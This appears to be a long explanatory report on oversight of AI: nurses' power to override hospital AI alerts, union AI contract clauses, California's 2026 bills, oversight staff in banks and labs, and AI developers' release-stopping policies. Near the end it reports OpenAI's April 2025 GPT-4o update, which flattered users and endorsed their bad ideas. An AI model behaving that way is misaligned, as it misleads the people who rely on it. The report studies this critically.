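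The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and a finding that many nurses cannot override a machine helps its case in bargaining and in legislatures. Nurses who have had trouble with AI may also be more likely to fill in a union's questionnaire. Neither point makes the answers false, and hospitals have their own reasons not to ask the question. The figures are reasonable evidence that some nurses cannot change what an AI system records about their patients, but weak evidence of how many.

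"Cannot override" is also ambiguous. A nurse might be unable to edit a score but free to ignore it, or able to edit it but likely to expect trouble if she does. Hart, for example, could not turn off the sepsis alert but refused to act on it.

### BioButton at UC Davis

In 2023 UC Davis Health in California introduced BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit and called it "transformational." Patients wear the small sensor on the chest, where it continuously tracks vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative who has worked there for 17 years, told Scientific American about the rollout.

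Before the rollout, Beebe asked for a formal discussion with the hospital's leaders, as her union's contract allowed. The nurses wanted to know whether the sensor worked on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says the leaders had few clear answers. They did tell the nurses that BioButton could help detect hemorrhagic strokes, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. Drowsiness, slurred speech and loss of balance come earlier, and BioButton measured none of them.

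This was a strong objection, and nurses were well placed to make it before anyone had put a sensor on a patient, but it did not block the rollout. Beebe felt that the leaders took the nurses' questions as resistance to technology. Once the device was in use, its alerts showed changes in vital signs without specifics, and Beebe says she often followed them up and found nothing.

The hospital stopped using BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital was finding that nurses caught problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health gave a narrower reason, saying it had piloted BioButton alongside its existing monitors and chose not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over them.

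Both explanations could be true, since nurses are part of how a hospital monitors its patients. But the hospital did not credit the nurses' objections in its statement, and it might have made the same decision based on the comparison with existing monitors even if Beebe had never asked for a meeting. So the case is weak evidence that nurses can get a system withdrawn. It is better evidence for running a pilot alongside the old equipment, because the hospital could drop the new device without leaving patients unmonitored.

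In April 2020, three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 patient arrived at the University of Michigan's hospital, nurses there reported a surge in alerts from a commercial sepsis model, and the hospital paused the alerts, according to EHRIntelligence. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* confirms that the nurses' reports led to the pause. The nurses had no measurements, only a sense that the number of alerts had become "untenable." Researchers later found the same increase at many of the 24 hospitals they studied.

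People senior to the nurses made both halting decisions. At Michigan, though, the nurses complained about their own workload, which they could judge better than anyone, and many of them noticed the problem at the same time. No manager had to decide whether a nurse or a doctor was right about a patient. Nurses may find it easier to get a noisy system suspended than to get one dangerous alert set aside.

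### A second superior or a supporting witness

An AI alert can weaken nurses' position by giving them another authority to challenge besides the doctor or charge nurse, or strengthen it by giving them evidence to make those superiors listen.

The experience of Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, supports the first view. Mitchell estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes nurses away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams and that it tests and monitors the tools continuously. Both accounts could be true, since a care team may be free to decide what an alert means while still being required to evaluate it.

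Sepsis Watch is the best example of the second view. Without it, a cardiac nurse would rarely have had a reason to phone an emergency physician about the physician's own patient. The score gave her a reason, and because the hospital had told her to call, she did not have to justify the interruption. She could then add what she had found in the patient's record.

Which view is right depends mostly on whether the nurse agrees with the alert.

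| | An alert has gone off | There is no alert |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse wants urgent treatment | The score supports her request | She has to rely on her own judgment, and a doctor may take the lack of an alert as reassurance |
| The nurse thinks urgent treatment is unnecessary or harmful | She has to argue against the score and any protocol attached to it | There is usually nothing to dispute |

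When the patient's record confirmed the score, Duke's nurses and the system agreed that the patient was at risk. Hart saw an alert but did not share its concern. Beebe describes patients whom nurses recognized as seriously ill before the device did. A doctor could easily make the mistake of dismissing a nurse's worry because the monitor is silent, though this has not necessarily happened in such cases.

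The strongest results for AI come from CONCERN, a warning system that draws on nurses' notes, which KMWorld's *Tacit knowledge contributes to better hospital patient outcomes* describes. In a trial with about 60,000 patients at four hospitals, researchers randomly chose which hospital units would use it for a year. Patients in those units had a 35.6% lower risk of death. Nurses' notes evidently contain early signs of danger that hospitals were not fully using. Doctors may have responded to a score when they would have discounted the same worry from a nurse, so the result does not show that nurses became more persuasive in person.

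Another approach does not rely on persuasion. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarizes a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that called the rapid response team automatically. The team responded more often and fewer patients died, although this association could have other causes. An automatic call spares nurses from deciding whether to bother someone senior, which many staff find difficult, but only when the software detects the problem.

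None of this helps a nurse who thinks the alert is wrong, and a more accurate system could even make her position worse. If doctors learn that an alert is right nine times out of ten, they will reasonably give more weight to it and less to the person who disagrees, including the one time in ten when the alert is wrong. She then needs either stronger evidence than before, such as a dialysis catheter she can point to, or a rule that holds the treatment until a doctor has examined the patient.

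AI oversight depends mainly on the bottom left box, because stopping a system means disagreeing with it. The view of the alert as a second superior is therefore more relevant here, though the other view may describe more of an ordinary shift. A hospital could truthfully report that AI had given its nurses more influence over doctors, even if those nurses had less power than before to refuse the AI's recommendations.

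Some hospital leaders do want nurses to win such disagreements. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, staffed a data science team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. Shah now advises colleagues to ask nurses before doctors and, if the two disagree, to "believe the nurse." This advice is generous but probably too simple, since doctors are sometimes right. It also applies to people building a tool, who have time to ask, so a nurse on a night shift cannot count on anyone following it.

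The SEPTIC trial at Columbia University (registry entry on Syfrah) randomly assigns sepsis alerts to nurses, prescribing clinicians, both or neither. The alerts follow fixed rules and do not use AI. Comparing the four groups could show whether patients do better when nurses get the alerts directly, but not whether a nurse can get a mistaken alert set aside.

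## Union contracts and protection for workers who override AI

A hospital can discipline or replace one nurse who refuses to follow an AI alert, but it can't easily replace thousands who strike together. American nurses' unions have begun to use that leverage to bargain over AI, and some of their contracts now include rights that a nurse could not have won alone.

A contract also gives more protection to a nurse who refuses an instruction alone. Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. Under a typical union contract, the employer has to show just cause, and if the union disputes the dismissal, an outside arbitrator decides. Federal labor law adds further protection. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), the Supreme Court heard the case of James Brown, a driver fired after refusing to take out a truck because he thought its brakes were faulty.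 His union's contract said that drivers did not have to use unsafe vehicles. The Court held that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes such a clause is engaged in protected group activity, even when acting alone.

Arbitrators usually expect workers to obey a disputed order first and complain later. The common exceptions are for orders that are illegal or would endanger the worker. A nurse in Adam Hart's position would probably have to argue that giving the fluids was illegal, because the danger was to the patient. A clause that lets nurses override AI could spare them that argument.

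Employers must bargain with unions over wages, hours and working conditions, but they can refuse to negotiate many other business decisions. LRI Online's *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare* (2026), written for employers, warns that technology that materially affects terms of employment could trigger the duty to bargain. A union can therefore demand talks about a system's effect on jobs more easily than about its accuracy. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Pushes AI Protections in Work Contracts* (2026) reports that unions in contract talks were focusing first on mass layoffs and surveillance.

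### Nurses' contracts at HCA and in New York

In 2024, more than 8,500 nurses at 17 hospitals and other facilities in six states bargained with HCA, one of the largest American hospital companies. Their union, National Nurses United, reported that nurses had authorized strikes but reached an agreement before calling any. The union said the new contracts would ensure nurses "have a say" in how HCA introduces technology such as AI.

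Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* describes a much stronger right at one of these hospitals, Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina. According to the union, the contract there ensures that the hospital will not use AI without union approval. That would let the union block AI, whereas nurses who only have a say can still be overruled. Both descriptions come from the union, and the hospital did not comment. Until a dispute tests the clause, it is safer to rely on the weaker description, that nurses have a say. Approval clauses are at least a serious demand, since LRI Online reports that a Penn State program for health care unions includes them in its library of model contract language.

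HCA nurses in San Jose, California, later won contract language against being replaced by technology. The contract runs until June 2030, and National Nurses United says its expiration lines up with those at 17 other HCA hospitals. Nurses at all of these hospitals could then threaten to strike over the same system at the same time.

Nurses at three New York City hospital systems went on strike on January 12, 2026. About 10,500 of them, at Montefiore and Mount Sinai, ratified contracts on February 11, according to Fortune (2026). Eight days later, about 4,200 at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a tentative agreement that included their first AI safeguards, according to *Victory*, an announcement from the New York State Nurses Association.

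The AI terms differ by hospital. Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026) reports that nurses at Montefiore may use their clinical judgment to override AI-generated patient care decisions. Mount Sinai only has to notify the union before it introduces technology that affects nursing. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) describes the protections at both as a way to keep nurses from losing their jobs to AI. A hospital could keep such a promise and still require nurses to follow every AI alert.

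Montefiore's clause comes closest to what Hart needed, but it may not go far enough, because it is most useful before a doctor has endorsed the software's recommendation. If a physician agrees with a sepsis alert and orders fluids, a nurse who declines is refusing a physician's order, and a right to override AI may no longer apply. A hospital could make the same argument about a protocol its own committees approved.

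A year earlier, nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital had won the right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Pat Kane, executive director of the nurses association, called this a first for nurses' union contracts in New York State.

### How Kaiser and its union alliance negotiated

Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health plan that runs its own hospitals and clinics, has more than 240,000 employees. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of them, including nurses, technicians and service staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides bargained over AI in 2025. The three researchers, two of them from MIT, sat in on the talks. Before the talks, Kochan had presented both sides with a plan for involving workers in AI decisions, and both could comment on a draft of the study, so the researchers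 were not entirely detached.

Seventeen union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August, for a total of more than 150 hours. They used interest-based bargaining, in which the parties explain what they need and why before they discuss terms. Managers mostly wanted speed, because they thought slow decisions would put Kaiser at a disadvantage and could harm patient care. Some privately doubted that another joint committee would achieve much. The unions wanted to protect their members' judgment, learn which AI systems Kaiser was using and take part in decisions early. The two sides spent little time on job losses because an existing agreement covered them.

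The longest disagreement was about what "early" meant. The unions wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a product. Managers said in some cases workers could realistically join only when Kaiser began planning how to introduce the product. One manager worried that a contractual right to be involved from "inception" would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start in so many places. The unions also asked repeatedly for an inventory of AI tools, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible.

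The word "override" also became contentious. Managers pointed out that licensed staff are already legally responsible for their decisions, implying that a license gives them enough authority to reject AI advice. But the unions also represent unlicensed workers, who may have good reasons to depart from a recommendation. The argument is incomplete even for licensed staff, since Hart's license let him refuse to act but gave him no power over the protocol.

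The final text does not contain the word. It requires AI to complement "clinical judgment and professional practice," with "the ability to intervene, as appropriate." The negotiators added "professional practice" to cover employees outside clinical jobs. The agreement does not specify who may intervene or who decides when intervention is appropriate.

The main new body is a task force with five members from each side. It discusses technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, invites experts and makes recommendations, but it can't block or suspend the technology. The unions had suggested joining the committees that already handle technology, but managers objected that much of that work is confidential, financial or highly technical. Kaiser's more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers will also propose uses for AI, so workers have more influence over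 which uses Kaiser tries than over whether it stops using a tool.

Few of the managers at the table made decisions about buying technology, and some union members wondered who did. That may partly explain the result, because managers who don't control purchasing can't easily share control of it. Kochan and colleagues admire the agreement and call it a landmark, but they concede that its statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails."

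The wage talks then broke down. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them for four weeks in early 2026. The parties kept the AI agreement anyway and attached it to each local contract that March.

Unions won an override clause in New York, where they went on strike, and a committee at Kaiser, where they cooperated. Two negotiations can't establish that these tactics caused the different results, and Kaiser's unions also went on strike, though only after settling their AI terms.

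### The nurses who bargain separately

The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, bargains with Kaiser for about 25,000 other nurses and has been far more confrontational. Its members struck for one day over AI in March 2026, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026), published around the start of September, reports that they were picketing Kaiser hospitals over AI again.

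Their contract already requires Kaiser to notify the union about new technology, but the union says Kaiser does not always do so. The union therefore asks members to report any new system they encounter and keeps its own list. This takes little effort and gives the union information that no single nurse could have. It also partly replaces the inventory that the Alliance failed to get. Kaiser declined to give The Markup a list of the AI systems it uses.

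In summer 2024, Kaiser began testing software that rated the empathy and tone of nurses who advise patients by phone. Nurses signed a petition against it, and the tests ended that November. Union representatives heard that managers might bring the software back. Kaiser would not discuss the tool, so the tests may have ended because of the petition or because the trial was over.

The Markup also credits the union with stopping a pilot that would have used cameras in place of nurses at the bedsides of confused patients. This is the best example of a union halting a monitoring system at Kaiser, but the article does not describe how the union did it or which contract clause, if any, it used. The dispute was also about jobs, and a union will fight harder against a camera that replaces its members than against a risk score that is wrong for a few patients.

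Nurses who override software can face pressure much milder than dismissal. Pa Vue, a Kaiser call center nurse and union representative, told The Markup that she had seen colleagues get lower performance scores after using their professional judgment to override software recommendations. Kaiser says that people review and oversee its call center tools. If Vue is right, a contract that only forbids firing nurses for overrides would not prevent this kind of pressure.

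### Which powers the contracts provide

| Right | Where it appears | What nurses can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Mount Sinai; the California Nurses Association's contract with Kaiser | Object before the system is running |
| Consultation | HCA; Northwell South Shore | Give management their objections |
| Joint committee | Kaiser and the Alliance | Discuss systems regularly and make recommendations |
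| Approval before use | Mission Hospital, according to the union | Block a system |
| Override | Montefiore; a vaguer version in the Alliance agreement | Reject a single output |
| Suspension or withdrawal | No example reported at these employers | – |

These union contract clauses don't give workers the right to stop dangerous work, which Swedish safety representatives have. No one has publicly shown that any of the clauses forced an employer to stop using an AI system. Nurses at UC Davis used their contract to get a meeting about the BioButton sensor, but the hospital introduced it anyway.

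Union contracts may stop some AI systems without leaving a public record, because a manager who expects a grievance may quietly abandon a plan. The contracts are also recent, and arbitration can take months. Still, a union that had used an AI clause to shut down a dangerous system would have good reason to publicize it, so the lack of examples is some evidence that such shutdowns are rare.

### California's bills of 2026

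A law can cover workers who have no union. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills California's unions backed in 2026. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers. The table covers the bills closest to AI oversight, some of which may not be among the nine.

| Bill | Main provision | Outcome |
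|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed clinicians' independent judgment; AI may not perform their reserved functions on its own | Signed |
| AB 2575 | Employers may not retaliate against patient care workers who override AI | Vetoed |
| SB 503 | Developers and deployers must identify and reduce certain risks of bias | Signed |
| SB 903 | A licensed professional must interpret mental health questionnaires that AI has scored | Vetoed |
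| SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act | Employers may not rely on AI alone to fire or discipline someone | Signed |

Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives the outcome of the four health care bills. Maxwell's *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the fifth bill.

California's AB 2575 would have protected workers who override AI. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of the bill's April version, employers would have had to notify staff that they could override a system when they judged that appropriate for the patient. Workers who suffered retaliation could have taken action against their employer. The bill covered anyone providing direct patient care within their scope of practice, so it would have helped some of the unlicensed staff the Alliance was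 worried about. It would also have stopped defendants from escaping liability by arguing that a worker should have overridden the AI, which addressed the danger of a nurse being blamed for a system she had no power to change.

Newsom vetoed it on September 30. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of his veto message, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that were beyond the office's expertise. The message did not discuss the liability provision.

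Deciding whether an employer punished a nurse for a proper override may require judging whether the nurse was right to withhold fluids, and a labor official is poorly placed to do that. But this seems to be a reason to bring in a clinical expert or a licensing board, and a fairly weak reason to offer no protection. California already forbids health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. That law probably protects a nurse who reports a bad alert, but it is less clear whether it protects one who overrides the alert without complaining.

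AB 1979 became law in a weaker form. The April version of the bill (California State Assembly, *AB 1979*, 2026) required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI system's output. The signed version calls for "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' judgment. Paubox, an email company that serves health care providers, reports that licensing boards will enforce the law from January 1, 2027. Those boards mostly license and discipline individual clinicians, so they may do little for a nurse whose hospital ignores her judgment.

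The No Robo Bosses Act offers a little indirect protection to workers who override AI. If an employer relies mainly on an automated system to discipline someone, a person has to review and corroborate the decision, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*. A nurse whose score fell because she disregarded software could at least explain herself to a person, although that person might be the manager who wanted her to follow the software.

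### Employers' objections

Kaiser's managers worried mainly about delay. The unions replied that early involvement saves time, and they described tools that Kaiser had bought or deployed before workers could comment. Both sides accepted that moving too fast can lead to costly rework, but neither measured how much time consultation would add or save. The objection is strongest against approval clauses, which could hold up a useful system for months, and weak against a right to override, which delays nothing until a nurse disagrees with a particular output.

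Hospitals can also argue that overrides make care inconsistent, since two nurses may treat similar patients differently. Cathy Kennedy, a president of National Nurses United, argues in an interview that nurses, unlike AI, can look at a situation critically and individualize the care (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). Her argument holds for a patient with failing kidneys whom a standard protocol would harm, but less clearly for a nurse who dismisses alerts because she is exhausted. The Romanian survey suggests that exhausted nurses are the most inclined to override. A short written reason for each override would help a hospital distinguish clinical judgment from fatigue.

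The most serious objection is that patients could lose alerts that save lives. The estimated benefit of redesigning sepsis care around an alert suggests the loss could be large. Unions reply that AI also produces false alarms and misses things nurses would notice. Both claims can be true of the same system, so the strength of the objection depends on whether workers can only override the AI for individual patients or can also suspend it. A mistaken suspension could affect everyone in the hospital, whereas a mistaken override puts one patient at risk.

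Hospital groups, health plans and technology companies also complained that AB 1979 defined AI too broadly and could cover widely used tools that are already regulated, according to KALW. LRI Online accuses unions of presenting AI as a patient care issue to recruit members, as it says they did with staffing ratios. Unions do have an interest in jobs, and National Nurses United wants hospitals to hire more nurses rather than use AI to cover shortages. But hospitals have an equally strong interest in saving on labor, and neither side's motives show whether an alert is wrong.

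A union contract could require a joint committee to review nurses' overrides of a sepsis alert within days and suspend the alert for a particular group of patients, such as those on dialysis, if clinicians confirmed a pattern. This would give nurses more than an override without letting any one of them turn off the alert for a whole hospital. Duke's written rule for Sepsis Watch already made staff concerns a reason to discontinue the model. A similar rule in a union contract could let nurses take the hospital to arbitration if it ignored their concerns.

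## How oversight staff get engineers and executives to comply

Few people employed to check AI are protected by a union contract. Compliance officers, risk managers and members of AI ethics teams are usually salaried employees whom an executive can overrule or reassign. Formal authority may not help them much, because engineers can ignore a rule, follow it only on paper or complain to someone senior. Researchers have studied how oversight staff gain influence in laboratories, the army, hospitals and banks, and more recently in AI companies.

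### Safety officers who collected the waste

In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Ruthanne Huising followed two groups of safety staff for two years at an American research university. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw viruses, toxins and other biological materials. The groups had similar qualifications and responsibilities. Huising focused on 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so the same scientists dealt with both groups.

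The biosafety officers did only the expert work. They reviewed research plans, assigned risk levels, trained staff and inspected each laboratory once a year, and left waste collection and supplies to contractors, the facilities department and the labs. The health physicists did the same expert work but also did the menial work. They collected waste, delivered containers, calibrated Geiger counters and took wipe samples from floors and sinks, which brought them into each lab two or three times a month.

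Professions usually hand off menial work because it lowers their standing, and the scientists did not treat the health physicists as equals. One faculty member introduced one of them to his lab by saying, "This is Mike, and he is here to tell you about some bullshit." But the health physicists learned from these visits which labs were rushing to publish and likely to make mistakes. They corrected errors on the spot, listened to complaints and did favors, such as lending their lab space to a professor who had to move.

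At a meeting about relocating several labs, the discussion of chemical and biological materials lasted 70 minutes and ended with the department learning it would have to hire expensive contractors. A health physicist then covered radioactive materials in about five minutes. He said his group would pack and move them if the scientists stopped using them two days beforehand. Although this meant a short pause in research, a faculty member thanked him afterward.

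Scientists raised seven complaints about the health physicists' rules while Huising was there, and the two sides settled them all inside the lab. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers. The managers were already trying to standardize safety work, and they used the complaints to take tasks away from the biosafety officers. They even asked the health physicists to take over disposal of biological needles and broken glass.

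Biosafety officers and health physicists both required scientists to keep lab doors closed, which everyone disliked. Administrators asked the biosafety officers which law required it, and the officers admitted that none did, so they had to give up the rule. Nobody asked the health physicists the same question, because nobody had complained about their rule outside the labs.

The comparison is unusually clean for a field study, but it covers only two groups at one university. Huising treats the groups' legal backing as equivalent, but the biosafety officers may have had less. Labs need a government license to use radioactive material, while many biosafety rules are conditions of research funding, so scientists may have had more reason to obey the health physicists. The number of complaints also measures acceptance, not safety. No accident had disrupted either group's arrangements in the previous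 50 years, so we can't tell whether the menial work made the labs safer.

For AI oversight staff, the equivalent chores might be running tests, writing documentation that engineers keep putting off, and sorting through users' complaints. An ethics office that only reviews forms would see engineers about as often as the biosafety officers saw the labs. Higher-status occupations may well judge problems themselves and leave lower-status staff to spot them, as predicted, but they could lose influence over the people they oversee as a result.

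The health physicists' method also has a drawback. They fixed problems privately, without a formal record, which spared scientists embarrassment and kept managers out of it. If AI overseers did the same, another team could repeat a mistake it had never heard about.

### Getting close without changing sides

Oversight staff who spend every day with engineers may start to think like them. Julia DiBenigno examined this danger in *Anchored Personalization in Managing Goal Conflict between Professional Groups* (2018), a 30-month study of mental health staff and commanders in four US Army combat brigades. Commanders wanted soldiers ready to deploy, and the mental health staff wanted them to have time for treatment.

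Only two of the brigades reconciled these goals. In both, each mental health staff member worked with particular commanders but still belonged to a clinic with professional colleagues. Where the staff had only their clinic, they and the commanders each pursued their own goals at the other's expense. Staff who had close ties to commanders but no strong base in the clinic came to adopt the commanders' priorities.

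Four brigades are too few to establish a rule, but Huising's health physicists had a similar arrangement: they worked in the labs but belonged to a separate professional group. A company could copy this by assigning each AI overseer to one product team while the oversight department decides the overseer's pay and promotion and supplies their daily colleagues. Giving the product manager control over the overseer's bonus would probably undo the benefit.

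*Rapid Relationality* (DiBenigno, 2020) examines how experts in less powerful jobs quickly build relationships that regularly get line managers, who run an organization's main activities, to cooperate. Building these relationships quickly would be useful in a technology company where managers often change jobs.

Oversight staff may also be able to keep influence without close contact. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?* identifies two routes to lasting influence among quality managers and similar staff in 12 Italian hospitals. Some shared information openly and connected the work of executives and clinicians. Others kept their knowledge opaque and worked as niche consultants. The second route sounds like the one that failed for the biosafety officers. It may work only when clients want the advice, and people under inspection seldom do.

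Most of this research is about getting people to follow rules that are inconvenient but do not cancel anyone's project, such as closing a door 40 times a day. Bank risk officers have a harder job because they have to restrain colleagues whose bonuses depend on taking risks.

### Bank risk officers before the 2008 crisis

The best-known measure of their influence is an index that Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built for 72 listed American bank holding companies. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2013. The banks held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007, and the index covers 1994 to 2009. It combines six facts, mostly from company filings:

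- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

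The researchers compared the index with "tail risk," the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was 13.2% lower, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to about 4.1%. The difference was smaller, at 5.4%, when the researchers compared different banks without adjusting for their permanent differences.

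Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

It is much less clear that the risk officers caused this. As with diversity officers, the employer's attitude may also have changed, since a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain everything, but they still think both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

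Banks with a higher index held fewer of the mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. This would be more direct evidence of what risk officers prevented, but the difference shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for the especially large holdings of the biggest banks.

The index also measures seniority and pay, but it does not record refused trades. Simply having a risk officer seems to have meant little. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst. The risk officer was among the five highest-paid executives in only about a fifth of the observations.

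Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) is more pessimistic. It found that large American banks increased their holdings of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. The researchers suggest that trading managers became less careful once someone else was responsible for risk, and that the new officers saw their job as earning more for a given amount of risk. Both studies could be right if creating the job has no effect or does harm, but giving its holder high rank does some good. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if their risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. This fits that explanation, but it too is only a correlation.

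An organization that suffers a disaster does not automatically give more power to the staff who might have prevented it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose shares fell the most during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks in later years, and did not strengthen them any faster.

### "Effective challenge" in bank guidance

In 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on the models banks use to approve loans, price securities and estimate losses. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the letter, effective challenge depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

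- Incentives: reviewers should not gain from approving the model, so it helps if they are separate from its developers.
- Competence: they need enough technical skill to find its faults.
- Influence: they need enough authority and support from senior managers for their findings to lead to changes.

Adam Hart was competent at the bedside but had very little influence over the sepsis protocol. A chief information officer has plenty of influence, but one who also buys the AI they oversee has poor incentives to oversee it well.

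In the full guidance, in the version from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024), staff in charge of risk controls were also supposed to have "the authority to restrict the use of models," which is close to a power to suspend them. Banks were supposed to analyze overrides, because a high rate was often a sign that the model needed revision. Under such a rule, a loan officer's overrides could supply evidence for someone else to suspend the whole model.

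On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced this guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the new guidance, the people who perform effective challenge should still have the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change." But its section on roles omits the earlier sentence about authority to restrict models, and its section on monitoring does not mention overrides. The regulators also wrote that the quality of a model review depends on its rigor "rather than on organizational structure," which gives a bank less reason to keep reviewers separate from developers.

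The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. A risk officer can therefore no longer tell a reluctant executive that ignoring the guidance will bring trouble with examiners, but can still warn about the consequences of a bad model.

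The regulators left out generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." An ordinary machine learning model that scores loan applicants is covered, but a chatbot that advises them is not. Banks still have to decide for themselves how to control the excluded systems.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap on November 4. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The framework (OCC, 2026) covers agents and uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It has sections on human control, accountability, and internal audit and independent challenge. Its effect on a risk officer's standing will depend on what examiners ask and how seriously they take the answers.

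Smaller banks are getting something similar. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### AI ethics workers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in the technology industry. Many of their companies had published ethical principles but had done much less to put them into practice, so the workers had to persuade product teams one at a time.

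The ethics workers faced three main obstacles. Product teams cared most about launch dates, and an ethics review could delay a launch. Companies rewarded results they could measure, and the benefit of avoiding harm is hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Workers who raised concerns took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalized backgrounds.

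These interviews predate most of the current AI industry, and 25 people are too few to represent it. But the third obstacle has become easier to see since then. Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team working on how to control much more capable AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sitting near engineers and having good relationships with them would not have protected these teams from executives' decisions.

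*Power and Play* (2024), a later study by Widder, Dabbish, Herbsleb and Martelaro, suggests that the definition of the job matters too. Three corporate teams and one activist team played a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics, then compared that discussion with their usual ones. Power within the team and ideas about what was "in scope" both affected whether people were willing to criticize a project. For example, an engineer may feel free to question a data set but think it is not their place to ask whether the company should build the product. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change products directly, though it might help critics find allies.

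OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model illustrates the difficulty of measurement. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but automated test results were good and users in a trial liked the update, so OpenAI released it. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company published an account of the mistake and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics were good.

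The testers noticed the problem and spoke up, but they could not stop the launch. It might have helped if the executives had listened more carefully, but very few models would come out on time if a vague feeling among testers could stop any launch.

### Who can stop a release

The three leading American AI developers each have a written policy on severe risks. They revise these policies often, so each column below describes one dated version.

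| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Technical teams, with comments from inside and outside the company | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders | Technical teams |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | An internal governance council |
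| Who stands above them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which hear of a decision to proceed before it takes effect | The board, which can reverse the decision | Not specified |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to being a named overseer who can halt a model, sharing that decision with the chief executive. The company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder. In the regulators' terms, a founder has competence and influence, but a large financial stake in the company weakens the incentive to stop a profitable model. The officer's authority also depends on a policy that the company can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

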